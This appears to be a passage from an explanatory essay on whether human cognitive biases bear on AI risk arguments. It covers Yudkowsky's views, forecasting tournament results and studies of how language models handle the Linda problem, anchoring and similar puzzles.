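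The risk argument is a conjunction of four premises. Suppose someone thinks each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, but a reader who finds every step convincing may feel much surer than that. But people also underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 52%. Yudkowsky emphasised this second error because humanity could die out in many ways. Which error matters more depends on whether the question is about one particular route to disaster or all of them.

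Research on biases can explain both high and low estimates of the risk from AI, so it can't be used to determine which are right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median answer was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion. The superforecasters may have been unable to take seriously something that had never happened, or the experts may have spent too long thinking about vivid scenarios.

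Yudkowsky warned readers against enjoying the search for other people's biases, and asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He also gave an example of his own overconfidence, a 90% chance he had once put on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025. He later called that statement complete gibberish.

The evidence bears out the main biases in people, but it is undecided whether they explain why people dismissed the danger from AI. That explanation is about the audience for the argument, so it would be just as true or false if AI were programmed by hand instead of built with deep learning. The risk argument doesn't depend on it either, because people can dismiss a danger for bad reasons even when the danger isn't real.

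### Would a designed mind make these mistakes?

Yudkowsky also applied the research to machines. In 2002 he wrote that humans are poor examples of minds in general, because evolution fitted their thinking and emotions to the life of hunter-gatherers. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he had argued that people evolved self-serving beliefs because they compete by persuading one another, and that a machine without this history would have no reason to share those beliefs. This was one of several advantages he expected machine minds to have.

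The forecast assumes that evolution built the errors directly into the brain. Yudkowsky called judging by resemblance "a built-in feature of the brain". Cannell objected in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that if people learn most of their mental methods, most biases "dissolve, or become learning biases". These biases would show only that people had not had enough time, energy or motivation to learn something better. He accepted that some limits might still be intrinsic.

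The evidence from children is mixed. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, argue that judging by resemblance can't be innate, because a child first has to learn what usually goes with what. Their earlier work found that children answered problems like Linda's no better or worse than chance until about age ten, when the description began to mislead them as it misleads adults. So Cannell seems right that learning matters, but here learning causes the error as well as helping to correct it.

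The other half of the experiment fits his view less well. Children aged 4 to 11 had to say whether one player or a team of two would win a game. For the team to win, both members had to draw a block of a particular colour. The children's tendency to make the conjunction error did not change with age.

Some errors might also appear in any mind with limited time. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argued in 2018 that even a sensible thinker should show anchoring, because it would start with a rough guess and stop adjusting it when further thought would no longer improve the answer enough to justify the time. A machine with more computing power could keep adjusting for longer, but it would still have to stop at some point.

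### Language models on the same puzzles

If people learn some of their biases from the world and from one another, a machine that learns from human writing may pick them up too. In a 2023 study, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it chose the feminist bank teller. In 2024, Gaurav Suri and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 was also susceptible to anchoring.

Newer models soon did much better on puzzles with definite answers. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski wrote new versions of questions like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. GPT-3 usually gave the tempting wrong answer, but GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right.

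A language model can answer a famous puzzle like the Linda problem correctly from memory, since textbooks explain it in detail. In 2024 Bowen Jiang and colleagues tested models on new conjunction problems and found that irrelevant changes, such as replacing the name Linda, could affect whether the models answered correctly. The same year, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave seven models a set of classic puzzles and found that the models often made mistakes, though mostly different ones from those people make.

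Anchoring has been harder to remove. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that telling models to ignore a misleading number, or to reason step by step, was not enough to prevent it. In 2025 Alexander Knipper and colleagues analysed 2.8 million answers from 45 models to questions about eight kinds of bias. The answers matched the human bias between 18% and 57% of the time, and larger models were often less biased.

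Pietro Bini, Lin William Cong and colleagues reported in 2026 that the most advanced models often gave the rational answer to questions about probability and other matters of belief. But on questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take, models became more like people as they became more advanced. This makes sense if developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, since a choice between gambles usually has no such answer.

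A model can pick up these errors from people in at least two ways. The simpler is imitation. A seller's asking price influences what buyers offer, and people write about both, so a model that predicts their writing has to learn the connection. The other comes from the training task. After a description of Linda, a sentence that mentions feminism is a more likely continuation than one that mentions only a bank. The model learns how well text fits what came before, which is close to the judgement that misled the students.

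In 2025, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky investigated where models' biases come from. They swapped the fine-tuning data between models with different pretraining, then tested the resulting models for more than 30 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning. The pattern of biases therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining, though later training can change it.

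Training also produces errors that have no human counterpart. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases. A model trained to predict text evidently tends to produce probable text even when the task calls for something else.

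The forecast that a designed mind would be free of human errors has been refuted for language models. They did not evolve, but they picked up human errors by learning from people, and they make some unusual errors of their own. Yudkowsky was closer to right about problems with checkable answers, where developers have trained away many mistakes that people still make.

The risk argument applies even to a machine with biases, as long as it outperforms people at the things that matter. A mind can be brilliant at mathematics and still let an irrelevant number sway its estimates. But biases that models share make supervision harder. If someone uses a second model to check the first one's estimate, and both learned from much the same text, the second may be wrong in the same direction.
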